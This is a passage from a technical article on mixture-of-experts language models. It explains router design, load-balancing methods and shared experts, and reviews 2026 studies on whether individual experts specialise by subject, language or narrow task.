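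Many recent models replace the softmax with a function that scores each expert independently. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 efficiently, reports that the model uses a sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-h})$, and then rescales the selected scores. With the logits above, this would give experts 1 and 2 weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, a more even mixture than the softmax gives.

The router has far fewer weights than the experts it assigns work to. In Kimi K3, it maps a vector of 7,168 numbers to 896 logits, one for each expert, using about 6.4 million weights. Each expert has about 33 million weights.

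### Module collapse

Without a mechanism to balance the load, this kind of training often ends with a few experts processing most of the tokens. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the imbalance reinforces itself. Some experts start with slightly higher scores, so they run on more tokens, receive more training and become better at predicting text. Training then raises their scores further. The remaining experts stay close to their random starting point, so when one runs, it performs badly and its score falls. Researchers call this module collapse, routing collapse or expert collapse.

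Shazeer and colleagues measured the load on each expert in a model with 256 experts, four of which ran for each word. Without load balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, so it ran for more than a quarter of all words. The model's perplexity was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 with balancing.

Imbalance also slows computation. Developers spread the experts across many processors, and the layer can't finish until the processor with the most tokens does. Fedus and colleagues capped each expert's load at the average number of tokens per expert times a safety margin. With 400 tokens, four experts and a margin of 1.25, each expert can take 125 tokens. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, no expert processes the extra 75, and their vectors pass to the next layer unchanged. With good balancing, typically fewer than 1% of tokens were skipped in this way.

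### A penalty for uneven loads

The most common remedy is to add a balancing term to the loss. In the version that Fedus and colleagues used, each token goes to one expert, and the term for a layer with $N$ experts is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to expert $i$ over the same tokens.

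If four experts each receive a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability, the loss is $4 \times 4 \times (0.25 \times 0.25) = 1$. If one expert receives all of both, the loss is $4 \times (1 \times 1) = 4$. If the shares of both are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is about 2.1.

The formula uses both quantities because training cannot adjust $f_i$ directly. A small change to the router's weights usually does not change which expert each token goes to, so $f_i$ stays the same, but $P_i$ changes smoothly. Because each $P_i$ is multiplied by $f_i$, the penalty pushes down hardest on the probability of the expert that already has the most tokens.

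The developer then chooses a factor that sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction error. Fedus and colleagues tried factors from 0.00001 to 0.1 and settled on 0.01. If the factor is too small, the router sends most tokens to a few experts, and if it is too large, the router sends tokens to unsuitable experts to balance the load. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a strong penalty noticeably worsened predictions. Shazeer and colleagues had seen almost no such effect, with perplexity between 35.6 and 35.7 across a hundredfold range of factors, but their penalties had a different form and their model was not a transformer.

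### An adjustable bias

Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, proposed a way to balance loads without a penalty. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The layer selects the experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the router's score. After each training batch, the method lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer, by a fixed 0.001. The weights on the experts' outputs still come from the original scores $s_i$, so the bias influences which experts run but not how much each one contributes.

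With sigmoid scores, the four experts in the earlier example score 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27, and experts 1 and 2 run. Suppose expert 2 has been overloaded and expert 3 underused for 60 batches in a row. Their biases are now −0.06 and +0.06, which makes their totals 0.67 and 0.68, so expert 3 runs in place of expert 2. The layer still weights expert 3's output using its original score of 0.62. The biases move only tokens for which the two experts had fairly close scores.

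In a model with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 52% above average with a penalty and 4% above average with the bias. Perplexity was only slightly better with the bias, at 7.92 compared with 7.97 with the penalty.

An older method, expert choice, balances the load perfectly by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens, instead of each token selecting experts. But whether an expert selects a token then depends on later tokens, which do not exist yet when the model is generating text. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a model with nine such layers and 16 experts per layer, the assignments could leak about 50 bits of information per token, enough to identify the next token. A model could learn to exploit this leak in training and then do worse when generating text.

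### Shared experts

Some knowledge is useful for nearly every token, and experts that each learn it separately duplicate each other. A shared expert, which runs for every token, can hold this common knowledge and leave the other experts free to learn different things. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the current form of this idea to DeepSeek's models. It also notes the practical benefit that processors can run the shared expert while they wait for data to travel to and from the others.

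Even with a shared expert, the router can collapse onto a few of the remaining experts, so developers also use a penalty or a bias. Shared experts are optional. According to the survey, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has none and relies on a balancing method that lets commonly useful skills develop in the ordinary experts.

### Why the size of the balancing batch matters

That method concerns which tokens the balancing loss counts. A training step for a large model may use a thousand text sequences, but each processor handles only a few at a time, called a micro-batch. Most training software calculated the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and averaged the results. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that calculating the loss this way works against specialisation.

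Suppose two experts specialise in computer code and two in literature. One micro-batch contains only code and another only literature, with the same number of tokens in each. In the first, the token shares are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and if the probabilities match these shares, the balancing loss is $4 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 2$. The loss for the second is also 2. Across both micro-batches, however, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens, so the loss for the whole batch is 1. Balancing by micro-batch therefore penalises specialisation and pushes the router to send some code to every expert, while balancing over the global batch (all the sequences in a training step) does not. Real micro-batches often resemble this example because developers tend to fill each one with text from a single domain.

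The fix needs little communication, because each processor shares only its count of tokens per expert, and all of them calculate the loss from the combined counts. Qiu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the two approaches on models of three sizes. For a model with 15 billion parameters, widening the balancing from 16 sequences to 512 cut perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 48% to 54%. The gains on other tests were smaller, and there was no gain on one test of Chinese knowledge.

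The larger batch helped because its tokens were more varied, not because it gave a less noisy estimate of each expert's load. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the loss from a random sample of tokens across the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch. In a smaller model this gave a perplexity of 8.04, the same as full global balancing, compared with 8.17 for ordinary micro-batches. Weakening the micro-batch penalty only lowered perplexity to 8.15 at the best setting.

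Global balancing also helped more when it started earlier. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching to it after 10,000 steps gave a bit more than half the improvement of using it throughout, and switching after 50,000 gave about a third. Routing patterns seem to form early and to be hard to change afterwards.

These experiments also cast doubt on how much of the bias method's advantage comes from the bias itself. Here are the perplexities for the smaller model:

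| Balancing method | Over 4 sequences | Over 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 8.17 | 8.04 |
| Bias | 8.52 | 8.08 |

The scope of the balancing mattered more than the mechanism, and the penalty did slightly better at both sizes. Wang and colleagues had defined their penalty over a single sequence but updated the bias from a whole batch, so some of the benefit they attributed to the bias may have come from the wider scope.

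With global balancing, some experts ran much more often for mathematics or code than for other text, whereas with balancing within micro-batches, the frequencies were nearly the same for every subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specialisation more rigorously. A high frequency shows where the router sends tokens, but showing that the model depends on those experts for the subject would require ablation.

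Global balancing slows training because processors may still receive uneven loads at any given moment. Each training step took 5.8% longer for the largest model. Adding a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and lost little of the improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, describes a similar compromise that combines an adjustable bias with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

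Another approach is to divide the experts into groups, one for each processor, and send every token to the same number of experts in each group. This evens out the work but rules out many combinations of experts. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, warn that experts in different groups may then learn the same things, making much of the capacity redundant even though the loads look balanced. They add one penalty to spread work between groups and another to encourage differences within each group. They report that the resulting model's perplexity is 5.6% lower than that of a comparable open model after training on 58 billion tokens.

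### How large these models are now

Four models show the scale that developers reported in 2026. Two are versions of DeepSeek-V4. The third is A.X K2, which the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as part of a South Korean government programme for domestic AI models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) presents the fourth, from the American company Arcee AI. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token.

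| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

Running only a few experts for each token saves computation, but the system still needs enough memory for all the parameters. A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer and runs eight of them for each token, plus one shared expert. Its predecessor had 192, and the developers added 64 more without increasing the number of active parameters. Kimi K3 runs 16 of its 896 experts, plus two shared ones. Smaller and older models run a larger share of their experts. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) lists four of 32 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and eight of 128 for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B,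 neither of which has shared experts.

One reason to use many small experts is to allow more combinations. A layer that runs two of eight experts has 28 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four smaller ones and running eight of the 32 takes about the same computation but allows more than 10 million possible sets. The number of useful combinations is surely far smaller, and it depends on whether the router can learn to tell them apart.

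### What the router does not do

A router only performs one matrix multiplication and ranks the results. Unlike a planner, it has no representation of a goal and does not compare possible sequences of choices. It selects the experts before any of them has run, and the layer then adds in their outputs without checking them. A router cannot reject a poor output or retry the token with a different expert in the same layer, whereas the scheduler in Hearsay-II could use the ratings of earlier results to choose what to try next, and a manager in Smith's contract net could announce a failed task again.

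Later layers provide limited feedback. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), and each has its own experts. A router in a later layer receives a vector that includes the outputs of earlier experts, so those outputs can affect which experts it selects. Control is centralised within each layer, but no router or other process coordinates the layers.

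Some layers do not use a learned router. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns experts based only on the token's identity, so the word "bank" would go to the same experts whether the text was about rivers or money.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, studied what may be a case of poor routing in models that accept both images and text. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 92.8% of a set of mathematics problems presented as text, but only 87% to 89% when the same text appeared as an image. In most cases where only the image version failed, the model had read the problem correctly but reasoned incorrectly. The images also changed which experts ran in the middle layers, where the experts most active on mathematics were concentrated. This change was larger for the image styles with lower accuracy.

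That correlation is weak evidence because it covers only three image styles. Xu and colleagues therefore intervened by raising the logits of the mathematics experts while the model ran. This brought consistent gains across three models and six benchmarks, but the largest was 3.17%, so routing probably accounts for only part of the problem. To find which experts to boost, they had to compare how often each one ran on about 20 sample problems and on general text, because the model has no signal showing that a router has chosen poorly.

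## What the experts in language models specialise in

Developers do not normally assign subjects such as mathematics, law or medicine to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, although the name "expert" suggests that they do. They train the model to predict text and to spread tokens across the experts, so any division by subject has to emerge on its own. Researchers still disagree about whether it does. Several studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

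### Early evidence from open models

Two early open models differed on whether experts specialise by topic. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, runs two of eight experts for each token. Its developers, quoted in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), were surprised to find no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that ran. OLMoE, from the Allen Institute for AI, runs eight of 64, and its developers found that texts from different domains used markedly different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, regard Mixtral as an exception and think the likely cause is sparse upcycling, a training shortcut in which every expert starts as a copy of the same trained network. OpenMoE's developers reported that its router chose experts mainly by the token itself, whatever the surrounding text.

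Comparisons of experts usually count how often each one runs on text from different sources, which can make an expert look more specialised than it is. Suppose legal text makes up 2% of a corpus, and one expert is ten times as likely to run on a legal token as on any other. Even so, only about 17% of the tokens it processes are legal.

### One group of experts for nine subjects

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested the common belief on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and business and law, and gave the questions to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded the router's scores at the last token of each prompt, averaged them within each domain, and listed the top $k$ experts, where $k$ is the number the model runs per token (six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite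 and eight in the others).

They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. Two random lists of eight from a pool of 64 would share one expert on average and score about 0.07. The overall similarity between domains was 0.87 in all three models, so the highest-scoring experts hardly changed from one domain to the next.

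In each layer they then identified a "standing committee" of one to five experts that made the list in more than 80% of the domains and had the best combinations of high and steady rank. According to the paper's abstract, these committees receive the majority of the routing weight, but in its layer-by-layer figures a committee holds more than half in only 15 of 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's 16. The highest share was 70.5%, for a committee of four in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where an equal split among the six experts that run would give any four of them 67%. Since the committees did not take much more than an equal share of the weight, the more interesting result is that the same experts came up across domains.

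Committee membership also depended on $k$. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure on OLMoE with $k$ set to six instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained.

The researchers tested whether the committees matter by blocking them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. The effect is large but hard to interpret, because they did not block a similar number of busy experts outside the committee for comparison. Only 5% to 19% of the answers the model did give were right, whereas guessing among four options would get about 25% right, so blocking the committee seems to have disrupted more than the model's knowledge of the subjects.

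### Similar vectors go to similar experts

The 0.87 may be misleading because multiple-choice prompts tend to end in the same way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick worked out from a router's mathematics what it can tell apart, which helps explain why these similar endings matter.

Since the router computes a token's logits as $Wx$, the logits of two tokens with vectors $x$ and $y$ differ by $W(x - y)$. If the vectors are nearly equal, the logits must be too. Their Proposition 1 makes this more exact:

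$$\|Wx - Wy\| \;\le\; \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x-y)\| \;+\; \|W(I-\Pi)(x-y)\|.$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which the vectors of real text vary most. The first term is the distance between the two tokens along those directions, multiplied by the most that the router can stretch any such distance. The last term covers all the other directions, and is small when the vectors barely vary along them. Two tokens that are close along the main directions therefore get similar logits and usually the same experts. (Usually, because a tiny change can still swap two experts whose logits are almost tied.)

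Dissimilar vectors can also produce similar logits. Kimi K3's router turns 7,168 numbers into 896 logits, so two vectors can differ along at least 6,272 independent directions without any effect on the logits. In measurements on the middle layers of five models, close vectors had similar logits, while distant vectors had either similar or different ones. These results support the claim in the paper's abstract that similar vectors are sufficient for similar use of experts, but not its claim that they are necessary.

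A simple explanation for why texts on different subjects use different experts is that their vectors differ, and the router chooses experts based on those vectors. This also explains why context matters more in later layers, after the attention steps have mixed in the surrounding words. In the first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used largely the same experts in an everyday text and in a programming text, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

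The last token of a multiple-choice prompt is often the same word or punctuation mark in every question, and the model's next task is always to produce one of four letters. The vectors at that position are therefore likely to be similar, which would lead the router to choose similar experts even if the model used quite different ones while reading the question. Something similar happened in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, where the model used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The patterns separated once it began writing its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the cause is the fixed opening of that model's reasoning output. They found no comparable effect in a model without such reasoning, so the result does not transfer directly to the models in the committee study.

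Wang, Xu and colleagues made one check outside MMLU, applying their procedure to 1,000 web texts from the C4 corpus. They again found committees of one to four experts per layer, with between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. This check covered only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and it grouped the texts by language, not subject, with English and Russian in one group. The result shows that small committees are not limited to exam questions, but they did not test whether the committees are the same for every subject in ordinary text.

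The C4 committees also had mostly different members from the MMLU committees. The paper lists 28 C4 committee places across 14 layers, and only eight went to experts also on the same layer's MMLU committee. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts seem generally useful. Most of the others were probably selected because of the kind of text.

Subject is only one of the things that shape a vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of expert use. The lists had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6 when different models had solved the same problem, and about the same when one model had solved two different problems. For lists of equal length, a similarity of 0.6 means that they share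 three-quarters of their experts. The lists were much more alike when one model had attempted the same problem twice. So the identity of the writer affected the choice of experts about as much as the problem did. But because every text was mathematical, we can't tell from this result whether mathematics as a whole uses different experts from law.

### Inside a single expert

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) examines the neurons within experts. An expert first turns the token's vector into a list of intermediate numbers, and each position in that list is a neuron. Neurons in ordinary transformers often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

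Herbst and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which run all their parameters for every token. They used 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming terms and pieces of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics). For each concept, the method, called sparse probing, went as follows:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
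2. Find the few neurons whose average activity differs most between examples and non-examples.
3. Train a simple classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone, and test it on tokens held back from training.

In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed a larger group. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that had about seven times as many active parameters.

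These results are an upper bound on how clean the experts are, because Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer for each concept and kept the best. OLMoE has 1,024 experts in its 16 layers, whereas a dense model has one feed-forward network per layer, so the search had far more chances to find a good score among the experts. The router had also partly sorted the tokens, because each expert was probed only on tokens sent to it. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts, but those models also tend to have more experts to choose from. The experiment shows that most of the tested concepts have a fairly clean neuron somewhere in the model, but a typical expert could still do many different things.

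They then tried to describe whole experts. For each one, they found 20 passages where it changed the residual stream most, and had a language model write a one-sentence label. Most of their examples are much narrower than a school subject. One expert continues the names of chemicals from their endings, another completes phrases after "and" or "or", and another closes brackets in LaTeX. Others handle the administrative geography of Iran and the rules of role-playing games. A few are closer to a subject, such as one for patents and legal citations.

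Another language model tested each label by using it to tell ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists, and that the two older views of them, as subject specialists and as simple sorters of words, are incomplete.

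A further test used sentences written to match an expert's label. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert on stock phrases should run at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. For 30 experts in OLMoE, the chosen expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the target word. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only eight of the layer's 64 experts run for each token, so any expert that runs and favours the target word will usually be among the top eight. It is more informative that experts ran consistently on sentences written for them but, in about 80% of cases, did not run on sentences written for other experts.

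Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into groups, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far each expert's output differed from the average of its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger for the narrow groups, and they take this as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But merging narrow groups into broader ones can only hide these differences, so almost any expert would score higher on the narrow groups.

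### Superposition and experts with several jobs

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert usually performs several unrelated functions, and that a label based on its strongest activity misses most of them. Their argument builds on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text that the network tracks, such as whether a word is French or a bracket is open.

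Take a vector with only two numbers, which has room for two features at right angles. Three features can still fit if they point in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To read a feature, the network multiplies the vector by that feature's direction and ignores negative results. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network detects A alone. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5 for each of them and −1 for C. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once, and features that rarely occur together interfere least.

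In a real model, the directions are unknown. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find them. It converts a vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the largest few entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because the autoencoder can use only a few entries at a time, each entry, or feature, tends to represent something recognisable, and researchers name it by looking at the text in which it is active. For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. For gpt-oss-20b, they used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features.

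A layer has far fewer experts than there are narrow topics in text, so each expert has to handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues compared two possibilities. An expert's topics might be related and form a subject, as anatomy, diseases and surgery do, or they might be unrelated, like the mix a neuron in superposition holds.

For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. Random assignment to 50 clusters of equal size would spread them over about

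$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

In the deepest layer tested in each model, the average was 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Experts were therefore only about a third of the way from a random collection to a single subject.

Both reference points are somewhat arbitrary. A broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so expecting a subject specialist to stay within one is too strict. If some clusters are much larger than others, random assignment would reach fewer than 16.6, and the experts would look even less coherent by comparison. Even with these adjustments, 11 clusters are unlikely to make up a single subject.

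Lasy and colleagues also tested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues under harder conditions. The original test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so a scorer that always answered "active" would have had an F1 of 0.67, not far below the 0.8 that most labels reached. The new test used 15 active and 85 inactive passages, which is closer to the share of tokens an expert receives, and did not limit the active passages to those with the strongest activity. Always answering "active" on this test gives an F1 of 0.26.

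| Method of describing an expert | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the 100 tokens it most often processes | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from its strongest activity (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description built from the features that predict routing | 0.49 | 0.60 |

For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels based on their strongest activity were so narrow that they scored zero. The feature-based descriptions often joined unrelated topics. One expert handled C and C++ programming commands as well as spices and herbs, and another handled medical conditions and electronic components. Even the best method made many mistakes, and its accuracy depends on how well the autoencoder rebuilds the model's vectors.

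Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why training produces such odd combinations. The first is that unrelated topics can share an expert with little harm because they rarely appear together, much as in the two-number example. The second is that load balancing over small batches pushes text on a single subject across many experts. They did not train models to test either explanation.

### Preferences for a language or a subject

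An expert that handles a mix of inputs can still be used more for some of them. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the average weight that routers give each expert on Hebrew and on English text. In a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, 56.2% of the experts received measurably more weight on one language than on the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

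*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) finds subject preferences among the experts in models that accept images as well as text. The method compares each expert's row in the router's matrix with the model's vocabulary, takes the ten closest tokens, and has a language model judge whether they belong to a given subject. The experts selected this way ran more often on inputs from the matching subject, across the model's layers. The selection uses no sample inputs, so this agreement does not simply result from choosing experts that had already run often on the subject. The method is noisy, since the language model occasionally assigns a word fragment or a punctuation mark to a subject.

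Lasy and colleagues accept that such preferences exist, but argue that a preference shows only that an expert helps process Spanish or programming, for example, which may be a small fraction of its work. The legal expert with 17% legal tokens would be an example.

### Neurons across expert boundaries

If each expert holds a mixture, the specialised unit may be smaller than an expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked all the neurons in a layer together, whichever expert they belonged to. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the layer's output over a set of texts:

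$$I = \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\, a_t)^2}\;\|w\|,$$

where $a_t$ is the neuron's activity at token $t$, $p_t$ is the router's weight on its expert (zero if the expert did not run), and $w$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output when active.

One study used six models and nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and split each group into two halves. For each half, it picked out the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Halves of the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random choice would give about 6%. The important neurons therefore depend a good deal on the kind of text, although different kinds share some of them.

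Part of this overlap could reflect which experts run, because a neuron's score is zero when its expert is idle. Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each half used the same number of neurons in each expert as it actually did, but with those neurons chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so texts of the same kind rely on particular neurons within an expert as well as on particular experts.

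The study also covered neurons that were important for only one kind of text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 16% of the experts held 83% of these neurons for a given kind of text, on average. Those experts' share of tokens was 26 percentage points larger for that kind of text than for the others. The gap was 13.5 points in OLMoE and under 4 in an older Qwen model. So routing follows subject to some extent, and more in some models than in others.

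The format of a text also affected which neurons ranked highest. Multiple-choice questions and free-form writing from the same category shared only about 35% of their top neurons, compared with more than 60% for texts in the same format. This strengthens the worry about the MMLU committees, because every prompt in that study had the same format.

A pruning experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that these neurons do different work. They removed half the neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts. When they chose which to keep by importance across eleven kinds of text, the model solved 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. When they kept the same number but chose them using only the five kinds that involve free-form generation, it solved 63.4%. The first method left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 61% of its original performance across all the tests, GLM-4.7-Flash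 with 66%, and the other four models with between 83% and 88%.

Tracking neurons during training also seemed more informative than tracking experts. Between successive checkpoints of OLMoE, the ranking of experts by importance hardly changed (a correlation of 0.99), while the ranking of neurons changed slightly more (0.94). These small changes added up, and the correlation between the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints of pre-training was only 0.34. Someone who tracked only the experts would probably conclude too early that the model had stabilised.

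### How far the findings agree

| Study | What it compared | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Top experts at the last token of exam questions | Similarity of 0.87 between subjects | One prompt format |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Busiest experts over whole solutions | About 0.6 for the same problem or the same writer | Only mathematics |
| Herbst and colleagues | Best neuron for a concept, and an expert's strongest activity | Clean neurons and narrow labels | Upper bound |
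| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict routing | About 11 clusters per expert | One deep layer in each of two models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Most important neurons for each kind of text | 58–74% shared within a kind, 15–24% between kinds | Mixes routing with activity |

An expert as a whole can be hard to interpret even when its individual neurons are easy to interpret, because it contains many of them. One may respond to programming commands and another to spices. This is consistent with the finding that subject affects which experts run, because the router can send more legal text to some experts without giving any of them only legal text. That would help explain why the standard model in the EMO experiments did worse on a subject when only the most relevant experts were left. The removed experts would have contained much of what the model used for that subject.

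The claim that an expert performs one narrow task is harder to defend. Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues both studied OLMoE, so their disagreement can't be due to a difference between models. The labels describe what an expert does when it contributes most, but are much worse at predicting when it runs. The broader sample of an expert's work seems the better guide to what it specialises in.

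The standing committees are also hard to reconcile with the neuron study, since both findings cover OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. If nearly the same eight experts led in every domain throughout a text, a small group of experts would be unlikely to receive 26 points more of the tokens from their own kind of text. The last-token measurement probably explains much of the difference. The choice of categories may explain some of the rest, because Chinese, code and chat differ from one another more than MMLU's nine domains do.

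Findings still differ on how strongly experts specialise by subject in ordinary text. Lasy and colleagues report that the experts they studied received text from the parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus, in nearly the same proportions as they occur in the corpus. OLMoE's developers and Zhou and colleagues found clearer differences between domains. The studies divided text differently and used different measures, so it is hard to say how strong this specialisation is.

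### Whether ordinary training could produce subject experts

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with this architecture can have one expert per task, for a simplified language made of sentence templates and tables of facts. A task might consist of the template "__ is in __" with pairs such as Paris and France. In the paper's construction, one attention head identifies the template and another identifies the subject of the sentence. The router uses only the template, so every sentence of a task goes to the same expert, which stores the facts for that task. The expert's size depends on its own templates and facts, not on the number of other tasks.

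The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Nandakumar and colleagues therefore trained one-layer models on sentences built from a public database of facts. With the usual prediction loss, each task spread over several experts, and adding a load-balancing loss did not change this. A clear match between tasks and experts appeared only when they added a loss that trained the router to use a specified expert for each task. Accuracy was about the same under all three kinds of training, so in this small setting a clean division of tasks made little difference to performance.

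## Training modules that work on their own

In the EMO experiments, small groups of experts from a standard mixture-of-experts model could not handle a subject alone. Nandakumar and colleagues got one expert per task only by adding a loss for that purpose. Other kinds of network might still form usable modules without being trained to, and several groups have looked for such modules.

### Neurons in undivided networks

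An ordinary network has no experts, so researchers must search for modules among its weights or neurons. In 2020, Csordás and colleagues found weights that served only one of two additions, although the network had learned the same operation twice. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported emergent modularity in ordinary transformers. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, cite that work as evidence that some units respond selectively, but call such specialisation implicit and hard to interpret or control.

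Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, none of them divided into experts. The 46 tasks covered language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For every neuron $i$ they calculated

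$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each prompt and $L$ measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and $L$ rises by 0.2 for each unit of activity. Its score is 0.4, an estimate of how much the preference would change if the neuron took its value from the other prompt.

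A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, even if the model cannot do addition without it. The method may therefore miss neurons that many tasks use, which would make the domains look more separate than they are.

Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The Jaccard similarity between two tasks averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. This means that two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 23% of their neurons, and two from different domains about 6%. Two random lists of this size would have a similarity of 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than chance would produce.

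They then ablated the top neurons for one task by giving them the values from the alternative prompt, and measured accuracy on another task:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
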